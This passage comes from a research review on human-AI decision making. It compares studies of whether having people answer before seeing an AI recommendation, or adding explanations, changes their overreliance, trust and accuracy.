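| Anchoring on the advice: people who see the AI's answer first start from it and adjust too little | Lower agreement than in a one-stage study, whether the AI is right or wrong |
| Anchoring on one's own answer: people start from their initial answer and adjust too little | The same |
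| Commitment: people want to stay consistent with an answer they have recorded | Lower agreement, but only if they record the answer; thinking about the case privately is not enough |
| Access to one's own reasons: people know why they chose their answer and not why the AI chose its own | Little difference from a one-stage study if people form an opinion anyway; explanations raise the switch rate |
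| Resistance to unsolicited advice: people push back against help they did not request | A low switch rate, and more use of advice in an on-demand study |

The two kinds of anchoring are difficult to separate because both predict that asking people for an initial answer lowers their agreement with the AI. Measuring accuracy doesn't separate them either, because the effect of lower agreement on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. The same mechanism could make an initial answer look harmful in a study with a more accurate AI and helpful in a study with a less accurate one.

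Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's data count against the simplest version of anchoring on a first number. Their blindfolded participants adopted the first estimate on the list only 12.3% of the time, compared with the 52.5% who kept their own estimate. Seeing a number first does not seem to be enough to anchor people, who may also need to know that they produced it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reject anchoring altogether, because their second and third studies did not ask people who knew the food for a first estimate. But somebody who silently thinks "about 200 calories" also has an anchor, so this argument only rules out anchoring on a recorded estimate.

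They also doubt that *commitment* explains their results. Their participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy, which gave them little reason to defend an earlier answer. In the third study, the blindfolded participants changed about 80% of their recorded estimates once they learned what the food was. This is weak evidence against commitment, because learning what the food is gives people a very good reason to change their estimates. Commitment could also be much stronger for a professional whose colleagues can see the first answer.

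People may resist advice they did not ask for. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* notes that people use advice they have paid for more than free advice of the same quality, perhaps because they value help they sought out, though they may only want their money's worth. In a two-stage trial, an unrequested recommendation that contradicts the participant's first answer might feel like a correction. However, Rader and colleagues found that people who had not yet answered were less receptive to advice than those who had, so having an answer to defend can't fully explain the resistance.

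None of the five predicts Spillner and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong recommendations after answering first. Rader and colleagues' work suggests one possible explanation. A first answer gives people something to check the advice against, and if the AI agrees with them on most cases, they may trust it enough to follow it when they disagree. This is speculative, and it would require trust to carry over from one trial to the next.

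### From human advisers to algorithms

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) applied the two-stage method to algorithmic advice. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice on the same question, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. In the first experiment, the advice was that a person in a photograph weighed 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight.

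| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice. The preference for algorithms did not extend to the 70 national security professionals in a later experiment, who gave little weight to advice from any source and were less accurate than lay participants when the advice came from an algorithm.

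"Appreciation" here means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, even if that weight is still too low. In a further experiment with 671 people, some participants received an algorithm's advice and learned that it was based on 314 people's estimates, while others received one person's estimate. By the formula above, the ideal weight is nearly 1 for an average of 314 independent estimates and about 0.5 for one person's estimate. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's estimate 0.24, so they weighted the algorithm more heavily but fell further short of the ideal weight.

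Because everyone in these experiments answered first, the results can't directly show whether timing matters, but another experiment is suggestive. Logg and colleagues told 403 people that they would estimate how a US state ranked for airline passengers, and asked in advance whose estimate should determine their bonus. Among those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. So most people would let an algorithm's answer replace their own before they had one, while people who already had an answer usually moved less than halfway towards the advice. The tasks and measures differ too much to attribute this difference to the first answer. Logg and colleagues attribute the gap between 88% and 66% to overconfidence in one's own judgement.

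### Numbers, classifications and explanations

Most of this research uses numerical estimates. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists typical tasks, such as estimating the price of a backpack or the average salary of business-school graduates, and describes the method as useful because it measures how far people move their estimates. Rader and colleagues' participants moved slightly away from good advice, which isn't possible with yes/no answers because they don't allow partial movement.

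Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited over 1,100 people for two-choice tasks, such as telling which city a photograph shows. Participants answered before and after receiving advice, using a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other. They changed their response in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. Whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a person affected how often they changed their response, but had little effect on how far they moved the slider when they did. They responded more often to AI advice about paintings, cities and incomes, and more often to human advice about sarcasm, which 80% of participants thought humans were better at spotting.

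The slider records changes in confidence that an ordinary yes/no study misses. Someone who goes from 90% to 55% sure of "graduate" has become much less confident, but the switch rate doesn't include this change because their answer is still "graduate". Low switch rates may therefore make people look more stubborn than they are.

Some evidence suggests that a first answer also hinders the use of advice when people choose between options. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which picking one of three alternatives made people worse at using the opinions of other group members. The assumption that people keep an answer the AI confirms also has a little support. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of the ten students in a pre-study changed such an answer, so the main experiment showed advice only when it disagreed with the participant's first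 answer.

Rader and colleagues' advice-first group saw the advice before the photograph, whereas participants in a one-stage AI study can usually choose where to look first. Some will work through the case before looking at the recommendation, which makes them more like two-stage participants. The gap between one-stage and two-stage AI studies could therefore be smaller than the one Rader and colleagues found.

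Incentives affect how seriously to take the initial answer. Yaniv paid a bonus only for final estimates, so his students had little financial reason to work hard on the first ones. If they answered carelessly, the advice would look more useful than it was, because careless answers are easy to improve on. As a sensible precaution, participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* and in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments were paid for accuracy both before and after the advice.

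The largest gap concerns explanations. Yaniv's account predicts that people will discount advice less when they see the reasons for it, but Yaniv, Rader and Logg all gave people an adviser's number without reasons. *More Isn't Always Better* added written explanations to the judge-advisor procedure and varied the number of AI advisers (one, three or five), but all 348 participants saw explanations and answered before seeing the advice. Researchers could test Yaniv's prediction by varying whether the advice comes with reasons, and they would also need to vary whether people answer first to learn if a first answer changes the effect of those reasons.

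## Experiments with lay participants that compare advice before and after a first answer

Several experiments have randomly assigned members of the public to see an AI's output either immediately or after attempting the task themselves. Three are often cited for, or claim, a benefit from making people think first, but they don't measure the same benefit, and one pools the two-stage design with two other procedures.

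### Predicting risk with an algorithm

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited participants on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group of 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. Another 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people whose outcomes the researchers knew, and estimated the risk for each from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

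The score for each prediction was

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Participants earned a bonus based on their scores.

Green and Chen compared six conditions:

- no algorithm
- the algorithm's prediction beside the profile (an ordinary one-stage design)
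- the same, with the algorithm's prediction already filled in as the answer
- the algorithm's prediction after a first estimate (a two-stage design)
- one-stage with an explanation, which listed the features that had raised or lowered the predicted risk
- one-stage with feedback, which revealed the true outcome after each answer

| Mean score | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
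| One-stage | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Two-stage, initial answers | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Two-stage, final answers | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The two-stage group did better than the one-stage group in both settings (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019), but the differences were only 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Green and Chen also report how much of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm each design closed. On pretrial release, the one-stage design closed 46% and the two-stage design 60%. On loans, the figures were 68% and 82%. These differences look much larger mainly because the gap itself is so narrow.

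More surprisingly, the two-stage participants' initial answers scored well above those of the unaided control group, even though neither group had seen the algorithm's prediction for that case. These initial answers were almost as good as those of one-stage participants, who could see the prediction. Based on the figures in the table, the initial answers already showed about 70% of the two-stage group's advantage over the control group on pretrial release, and about 75% on loans.

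Green and Chen's explanation is that people learned to make better predictions by seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases. Participants may simply have learned that most risks are moderate. About 32% of the sampled defendants were rearrested or missed court, so somebody who ignored the profiles and answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.781, better than the one-stage group and practically equal to the two-stage group. On loans, the same answer would have scored about 0.806. The feedback group's results fit this reading. After seeing the first outcome, which could only be yes or no, many of its members moved their predictions towards 0% and 100%, and their scores fell to 0.751 and 0.779.

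This matters for any study that treats initial answers as a record of what people can do alone. On pretrial release, the improvement from the algorithm is 0.010 when measured from initial to final answers and 0.032 when measured against the control group. The first measure leaves out whatever people learned from the algorithm on earlier cases, so here it would understate the benefit by about two thirds.

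Participants did not get better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Two-stage participants gave its predictions no more weight when those predictions were more accurate, and in both settings their ratings of its accuracy tended to be higher when it had done worse. Across conditions, groups scored higher when their members more often gave exactly the algorithm's number (p = 0.012 for pretrial release and p = 0.055 for loans). Participants seem to have done better largely by staying closer to the algorithm's predictions, which helped because the algorithm was more accurate than they were.

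The two-stage design reduced one racial disparity. Relative to the algorithm's prediction, one-stage participants set the risk for black defendants an average of 2.3 percentage points higher than for white defendants, compared with 0.6 points in the two-stage group. Green and Chen also report a smaller disparity in how strongly the algorithm influenced people to raise their predictions, but that comparison is less reliable because they measured influence from each person's own initial answer in the two-stage group and had to use the control group's average for everyone else.

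The experiment can't show whether giving a first answer helps people use explanations, because the two-stage group didn't get any. The one-stage group with explanations scored no better than the one-stage group without them.

A later experiment on rearrest predictions, by Fogliato and others in 2021, found less of a difference. According to *Beyond AI advice*, 531 people each judged 40 offender profiles. They received feedback on the outcomes of the first 14, and for the rest they saw an algorithm's prediction either upfront or after making a first prediction themselves. Fogliato and others concluded that the two conditions gave similar results. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best score a rational decision-maker could have achieved differed between the conditions. Still, together with the tiny effects in Green and Chen's study, the result suggests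 that timing matters little for the average accuracy of lay risk predictions. One reason may be that some people work through the case first anyway. A participant in Green and Chen's study reported having "tried not to look at it until I came to my own conclusion".

### When the AI is wrong

Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes, a change that average accuracy can hide. In the meal-photograph task, their 199 participants chose which ingredient to take out (the right one was the highest in carbohydrates) and what to replace it with, each from a list of about ten options.

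The researchers simulated an AI that identified this ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates, which was low in carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful participant could notice that, for example, the rice was missing. The explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each suggested replacement.

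Two conditions showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three used cognitive forcing: the on-demand button, the two-stage design and the 30-second wait. A sixth condition had no AI. Each participant worked under two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | Immediate explanations | Cognitive forcing |
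|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreement with the wrong AI on what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices optimal, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices optimal, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, participants with no help found the right ingredient 49% of the time, and those given immediate explanations almost never did. Participants with cognitive forcing found it 27% of the time, so forcing recovered a bit less than half of the loss. They also agreed with the wrong AI less often, although some who agreed might have chosen the same wrong ingredient alone. Comparing 27% with 49% avoids that problem because the unaided control group judged the same meals.

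Overall accuracy was practically the same with and without forcing, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve it.

The 27% figure pools three different timings, so it is not a result about the two-stage design alone, though people often cite it that way. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three timings, but quite large differences could have gone undetected. Participants made 663 scored decisions about wrong recommendations across the five conditions with AI, or about 130 per condition, from roughly 44 people each.

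The three procedures could also work in different ways. Participants in the on-demand condition who never pressed the button did not see the wrong recommendation, so they could match it only by coincidence. That would reduce overreliance without making anyone better at evaluating advice. Request rates, which researchers have measured in face-matching tasks, help to distinguish not seeing the advice from evaluating it better. In the two-stage condition, everyone saw the recommendation but already had their own answer to compare it with. In the wait condition, participants had time to think but were not required to use it.

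### Testing the first answer and the delay separately

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) describe the meal experiment as showing that the two-stage condition reduced overreliance, even though two of them had worked on that experiment. The experiments in their 2023 paper test that claim better because they compared the two-stage design directly with immediate advice.

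Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation was an intermediate step in the reasoning, which participants could check against the rules. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without on-screen timers.

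| | Accuracy score | Agreement when the AI was wrong or suboptimal | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, no timer | 0.74 | 51% | 48 |
| Two-stage, no timer | 0.75 | 37% | 65 |
| One-stage, timer | 0.72 | 56% | 39 |
| Two-stage, timer | 0.75 | 42% | 56 |

Participants in the two-stage group agreed with bad recommendations 14 percentage points less often, with or without a timer. However, in this experiment Swaroop and colleagues report significant differences in agreement between the two-stage group and a group that received a random mixture of procedures, not between the two-stage and one-stage groups.

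Working under a timer also changed how people behaved afterwards, so a second experiment with 316 participants gave each person a timer either throughout or not at all. Without a timer, the groups with AI did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with bad recommendations (p = 0.10). With a timer, one-stage participants agreed with bad recommendations more often than two-stage participants did (p = 0.04). Accuracy was similar either way.

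This is modest evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces overreliance. It is clearest when people are in a hurry, perhaps because people with plenty of time may check the AI's answer anyway. But the effect can't be general, since Spillner and colleagues' 2026 experiment found more overreliance in the two-stage design. Two-stage participants in the first experiment also took about 17 seconds longer per puzzle.

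In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested a forced delay in online and in-person studies where people used an algorithm's advice on simple visual recognition tasks. The algorithm's speed varied between participants. In a thesis on the same line of work, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms responded more slowly.

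That pattern is more encouraging than a general fall in agreement, because it suggests that people got better at telling good algorithms from bad ones. It also counts against the explanation that people take a slow response as a sign that the algorithm is working hard, since that should make them follow bad algorithms more as well. In interviews, in-person participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own process with the algorithm's.

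According to the thesis, the effect was weaker for bad algorithms, and the comparison concerns an algorithm's overall quality. The meal task required people to spot the occasional mistakes of a good algorithm, which is harder than learning that an algorithm is generally poor. The interviews are also the only sign that people formed their own opinions while they waited.

### Ratings and need for cognition

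If people dislike a procedure that makes them think, they may avoid it outside the laboratory. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how well a design reduces overreliance and how much people like it. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, support this only in part:

| | No AI | Immediate explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
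| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Immediate explanations and forcing differed significantly only in complexity, and people did not find the task harder with forcing. The stronger support comes from the correlations between higher trust and liking and worse performance on meals where the AI was wrong. These may partly reflect differences between participants, since people who trust an AI more are likely to copy more of its mistakes under any procedure.

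The researchers also used four questionnaire items to measure *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They then split participants at the median score.

| | High need: immediate | High need: forcing | Low need: immediate | Low need: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Both choices optimal, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
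| Agreement with the wrong AI on what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But the two groups' gains in removing the correct ingredient were nearly equal, at 21 and 17 points, and both were significant. The evidence for a difference comes from getting both choices right and from agreement with the AI, where the change was significant in one half of the sample but not in the other. That isn't enough to show that the two halves responded differently. The researchers tested each half separately instead of comparing the changes, so there is little evidence for their concern, though it is reasonable.

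People who enjoy thinking agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong. The other group made more mistakes of their own (38% of answers with immediate explanations, against 16%), which left fewer answers that could match the AI's. A low agreement rate with a wrong AI can therefore just mean that people were wrong in some other way.

People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the immediate ones. The others showed no such dislike. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might therefore accept and benefit from stricter procedures.

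### Help that is always right

In the third experiment, reported in *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in the UK two brain teasers to solve with ChatGPT's help, each with five answers to choose from. One was the bat-and-ball problem. In its usual form, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The other was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show after the host has opened a losing one.

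Participants with assistance could click on up to three prepared prompts per problem to see correct replies from ChatGPT. One group had the prompts from the start. The other group first saw each problem without the prompts and could answer or skip ahead, then saw it again with them. Almost everyone in the second group gave an answer before seeing the prompts.

| | Participants | Correct answers | Prompts used in total | Prompts per person |
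|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 50 | 33% | – | – |
| Prompts available immediately | 41 | 49% | 26 | 0.63 |
| Prompts available after a first answer | 39 | 67% (first answers: 38%) | 52 | 1.33 |

Hussein Keke and colleagues call the second group "concurrent", but its members saw ChatGPT's reply only if they clicked. In this report's terms, both assisted groups had an on-demand design, and participants in one of them also gave an initial answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a first attempt makes people more likely to seek help, and the results suggest that it does. People who have just struggled with a puzzle may be more aware that they need help, or may be more curious about the answer.

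The difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. It was 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 34, and the researchers did not correct for making three comparisons between groups. The group that answered first also had two attempts at each problem. Some people might have corrected themselves on a second look without any help, and being asked again could have hinted that the first answer was wrong. A control group that answered twice without ChatGPT would have shown whether the second attempt alone improved accuracy.

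The exclusions may also have made assistance look more effective than it was. The researchers removed three people who failed an attention check and 17 who gave inconsistent responses, such as saying they had used ChatGPT when they hadn't clicked a prompt. If each group started with 50 people, all 20 came from the two assisted groups, so careless participants were removed only from those groups. The comparison between the two assisted groups should be less affected, because they lost similar numbers.

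ChatGPT's help was always correct, so nobody could overrely on it, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine overreliance. In the earlier formula for relative self-reliance, the denominator is therefore zero. The study does measure how much useful help people took up, and they left a lot of it unused. Thirty of the 78 first answers were right, compared with 52 of the final ones. If nobody abandoned a right answer, people corrected 22 of their 48 mistakes, or 46%, even though they could get a correct solution with one click. Some of the remaining mistakes may be underreliance, but others probably came from people who never asked for help and so had no advice to reject.

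Hussein Keke and colleagues interpret the results as a shift from intuitive to analytical thinking, but they did not measure thinking directly. People who copy a correct answer from ChatGPT get the same score as people who work through its reasoning.

### What would change with a different AI

Of the three experiments, Buçinca and colleagues' finding about wrong recommendations is the most likely to survive a change in the AI's error rate, because it already describes only the cases where the AI was wrong. Their finding that overall accuracy did not differ is much more fragile. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so

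overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

Working backwards from the published averages, people removed the correct ingredient on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right if they had immediate explanations, about 67% with forcing and about 40% with no AI. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, overall accuracy would be:

| Share of meals where the AI is wrong | No AI | Immediate explanations | Cognitive forcing |
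|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 66% | 63% |
| 25% (actual) | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| 40% | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| 50% | 44% | 40% | 47% |

Forcing gives higher overall accuracy when the AI is wrong on more than about 21% of meals. On the stricter measure, which requires both choices to be optimal, the threshold is about 44%. These figures are rough, because small errors in the averages would change them a lot and people might well trust a worse AI less. Even so, an experimenter could make forcing look helpful, harmful or irrelevant to overall accuracy just by choosing how often the simulated AI makes mistakes.

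Green and Chen's result depends more heavily on having a good algorithm. Their participants scored better because they moved towards predictions that were better than their own, but they did not adjust their reliance to the quality of those predictions. If the algorithm were worse than the participants, the same behaviour would lower their scores. Their initial answers might also get worse as they learned from bad examples.

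There is nothing to calculate for the brain teasers because no one saw a wrong reply. A first attempt might also make people ask for unreliable help more often, since they decide whether to ask before they see the reply. Whether that improved their answers would depend on how well they could spot a bad reply.

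## Experiments on whether the effect of explanations depends on the task structure

Green and Chen gave explanations only in a one-stage design, and the AI's advice in the meal-photograph experiment always included an explanation. To test whether explanations affect people differently when they have already answered, researchers need to vary the task structure and the explanation separately in the same experiment.

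### Varying both at once

Spillner and colleagues tested this with their student-dropout task. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 298 completed the study. Everyone judged the same 15 student records in a random order and learned only at the end how many they had got right. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%). The researchers chose this accuracy because people in a pre-study were right about 70% of the time, so neither copying the AI nor ignoring it was an obviously good strategy.

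Participants worked in a one-stage or a two-stage design, and saw the AI's recommendation either alone or with three features of the record highlighted. Afterwards they rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 3.25 (78 people) | 3.09 (74 people) |
| Two-stage | 3.20 (72 people) | 3.34 (74 people) |

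The two-stage design increased overreliance, which Spillner and colleagues measured as agreement with wrong recommendations (β = 0.46, p = .001). The odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-stage design. For example, if one-stage participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, two-stage participants would accept about 61%. Overall agreement rose less, and not quite significantly (β = 0.18, p = .06). Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, and their effect did not differ significantly between the two designs.

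The effect of explanations on reported trust did depend on the task structure. Participants reported higher trust with explanations than without them in the two-stage design, but lower trust in the one-stage design. Spillner and colleagues suggest this could be one reason earlier studies of explanations and trust disagree.

That may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that neither difference is statistically significant by itself, and that the gap between them is only just significant (p of about .04). The researchers' regression, which also controls for people's knowledge of the subject and experience with AI, gives a clearer result (p < .01). So there is some evidence that explanations affect trust differently in the two structures, but much less that they raise it in one or lower it in the other.

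People who felt they knew enough about university studies reported higher trust in the two-stage design, while those who didn't reported higher trust in the one-stage design. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who could easily assess a record themselves trusted the AI more because its prediction and explanation confirmed their own reasoning. If so, the extra trust is not necessarily deserved, since an AI that makes the same mistake as a person would also confirm that person's reasoning.

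### Trust and reliance

The trust result is weak evidence that explanations change how people use advice, because people who trusted the AI more were only slightly more likely to follow it. The correlation between reported trust and the agreement rate was 0.25, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

One possible reason is that the agreement rate includes answers people would have given anyway. Two-stage participants had an average switch rate of 34.7%, and participants overall agreed with the AI 73.3% of the time. The agreement formula implies that first answers matched the recommendation in roughly 60% of cases, so most of the agreement did not depend on trust in the AI. The switch rate excludes those cases, yet its correlation with trust was also 0.25. But each person's switch rate is based on only about six disagreements, so chance alone would weaken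 that correlation.

The experiment has other limits:

- **The AI was simulated.** The researchers fixed its answers in advance and then highlighted the three features that best fitted each answer. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore saw the best available case for the wrong answer, and the explanations could not reveal a systematic weakness in the AI.
- **Nothing was at stake.** Participants received a flat £3 and knew that the scenario was imaginary. Spillner and colleagues point out that careless two-stage participants would probably have stuck to their first answers, which would have reduced overreliance rather than increased it.
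- **There were only four wrong recommendations.** With 298 participants, this gives nearly 1,200 decisions, but they all concern the same four students. The statistical model allows some records to be harder than others. It does not allow the effect of the two-stage design to vary between records, so one or two unusual students could be responsible for much of the result.

### Comparisons that isolate the explanation

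To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers should compare the same recommendation with and without an explanation, within one task structure. Other comparisons can go wrong, as Spillner and colleagues' trust ratings show.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage: with explanation minus without | Explanation | −0.16 |
| Two-stage: with explanation minus without | Explanation | +0.14 |
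| Two-stage minus one-stage, both without explanation | Structure | −0.05 |
| Two-stage minus one-stage, both with explanation | Structure | +0.25 |
| Two-stage without explanation minus one-stage with | Both | +0.11 |
| Two-stage with explanation minus one-stage without | Both | +0.09 |

The last two comparisons can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of its timing. Spillner and colleagues describe Green and Chen's experiment as comparing a two-stage design with a one-stage design that includes an explanation. But Green and Chen also had a one-stage group without explanations, which gives a cleaner test of the structure. Researchers need all four groups to learn whether the effect of explanations depends on the structure, because they have to subtract the first difference in the table from the second.

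Most studies isolate the effect of explanations within only one task structure. The most encouraging result comes from Cohen and colleagues' one-stage experiment, which used questions from the American law-school admission test. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
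| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations improved both columns. If they had simply made people more willing to follow the AI, the first column would have improved and the second would have worsened, so people seem to have used the explanations to tell good answers from bad ones. But on the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's written explanations found the right answer in only 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the lowest figure among the groups with AI help, although the differences were not quite significant (p = .055).

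Even within one task structure, the groups being compared can differ in ways other than the explanations they see. In the visual-puzzle experiment, the recommendation-only group saw a mixture of answers from two AI models, while each explanation group saw answers from only one. Nobody has shown that the gain on the logic questions would also occur in a two-stage design, where people would give their own answer before reading the AI's reasoning.

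Other clean comparisons found less benefit from explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions plus explanations from a language model. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found only a small gain from explanations.

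### Whether participants read the explanations

An explanation can help people judge a recommendation only if they read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, by the same team as the 2026 experiment, examined this in an exploratory analysis of 283 people who did the student task in a two-stage design. 72 people saw no explanation, 74 saw highlighted features, 74 read a text and 63 saw a bar chart. The first two groups seem to be the two-stage participants from the 2026 paper, since the task and group sizes are the same. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence.

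For the text and bar-chart groups, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

The hidden instruction was in the easiest case of the set, and everyone who saw it had already given the answer that the AI recommended, so they had little reason to read on. The result shows that people skip explanations of answers they already agree with, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do when the AI contradicts them.

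When the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, the participant took 54% as long over the second answer as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with a text explanation, though text takes longer to read. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 44.8% of cases.

People therefore seem to pay more attention to the explanation when they disagree with the recommendation. If first answers match the recommendation about 60% of the time, people in a two-stage study may look closely at the explanation in fewer than half of the trials. An average over all trials will then understate the explanation's effect when people read it. The researchers expect people in one-stage studies to behave similarly when they form a quick opinion of their own, although a one-stage study can't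 show which trials involved a disagreement.

Reading an explanation is also different from using it well. Across all groups, participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. The researchers divided the results by whether people had used AI before:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
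| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience found the texts persuasive whether or not the AI was right. People with experience were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they read a text, but with bar charts they followed wrong recommendations slightly more often than right ones. These are descriptive results from small subgroups, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

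Comparing text and bar-chart explanations with no explanation is also problematic, because the researchers collected the data on those explanations in a second round, with new participants and a real model in place of the simulated AI. Those changes could partly explain the higher switch rates. Within the first round, highlighting did not significantly increase switching.

People who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it. They may have become attached to answers they had worked on, but they may also have spent longer on records where they found good reasons for their answer. This result and the 2026 finding that the two-stage design increased overreliance can both be true, although they seem to conflict. This result compares answers within the two-stage design, while the 2026 finding compares that design with a one-stage design.

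### Asking first to make people engage

Some researchers choose a two-stage design because they want participants to take the task seriously. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, first posted in December 2024, 400 participants answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice written by the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again.

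The researchers wanted to imitate someone who is already working on a problem when they turn to an AI, such as a student who tries an exercise before checking it with ChatGPT. Paid online participants have no such involvement, so the researchers made them answer first. They argue that this lack of involvement can inflate overreliance in one-stage studies.

Everyone received the AI's reasoning, but its presentation varied. The control group also saw the recommended answer. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. For the fourth, the researchers removed the explicit answer, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning. On the admission questions, people switched to the AI's answer in these shares of disagreements:

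| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| No explicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = .04). That was one significant improvement among 12 comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy.

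In the jar task, no change improved the ratio. Removing the explicit answer reduced the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some of them didn't want to finish the calculation.

The 2026 experiment gives reason to doubt the argument for having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues found less overreliance in their one-stage groups, and they should have found more if one-stage designs generally inflated it. Answering first did not guarantee low overreliance in the language-model study either, where the control group still accepted 56% of wrong advice that contradicted their own answers.

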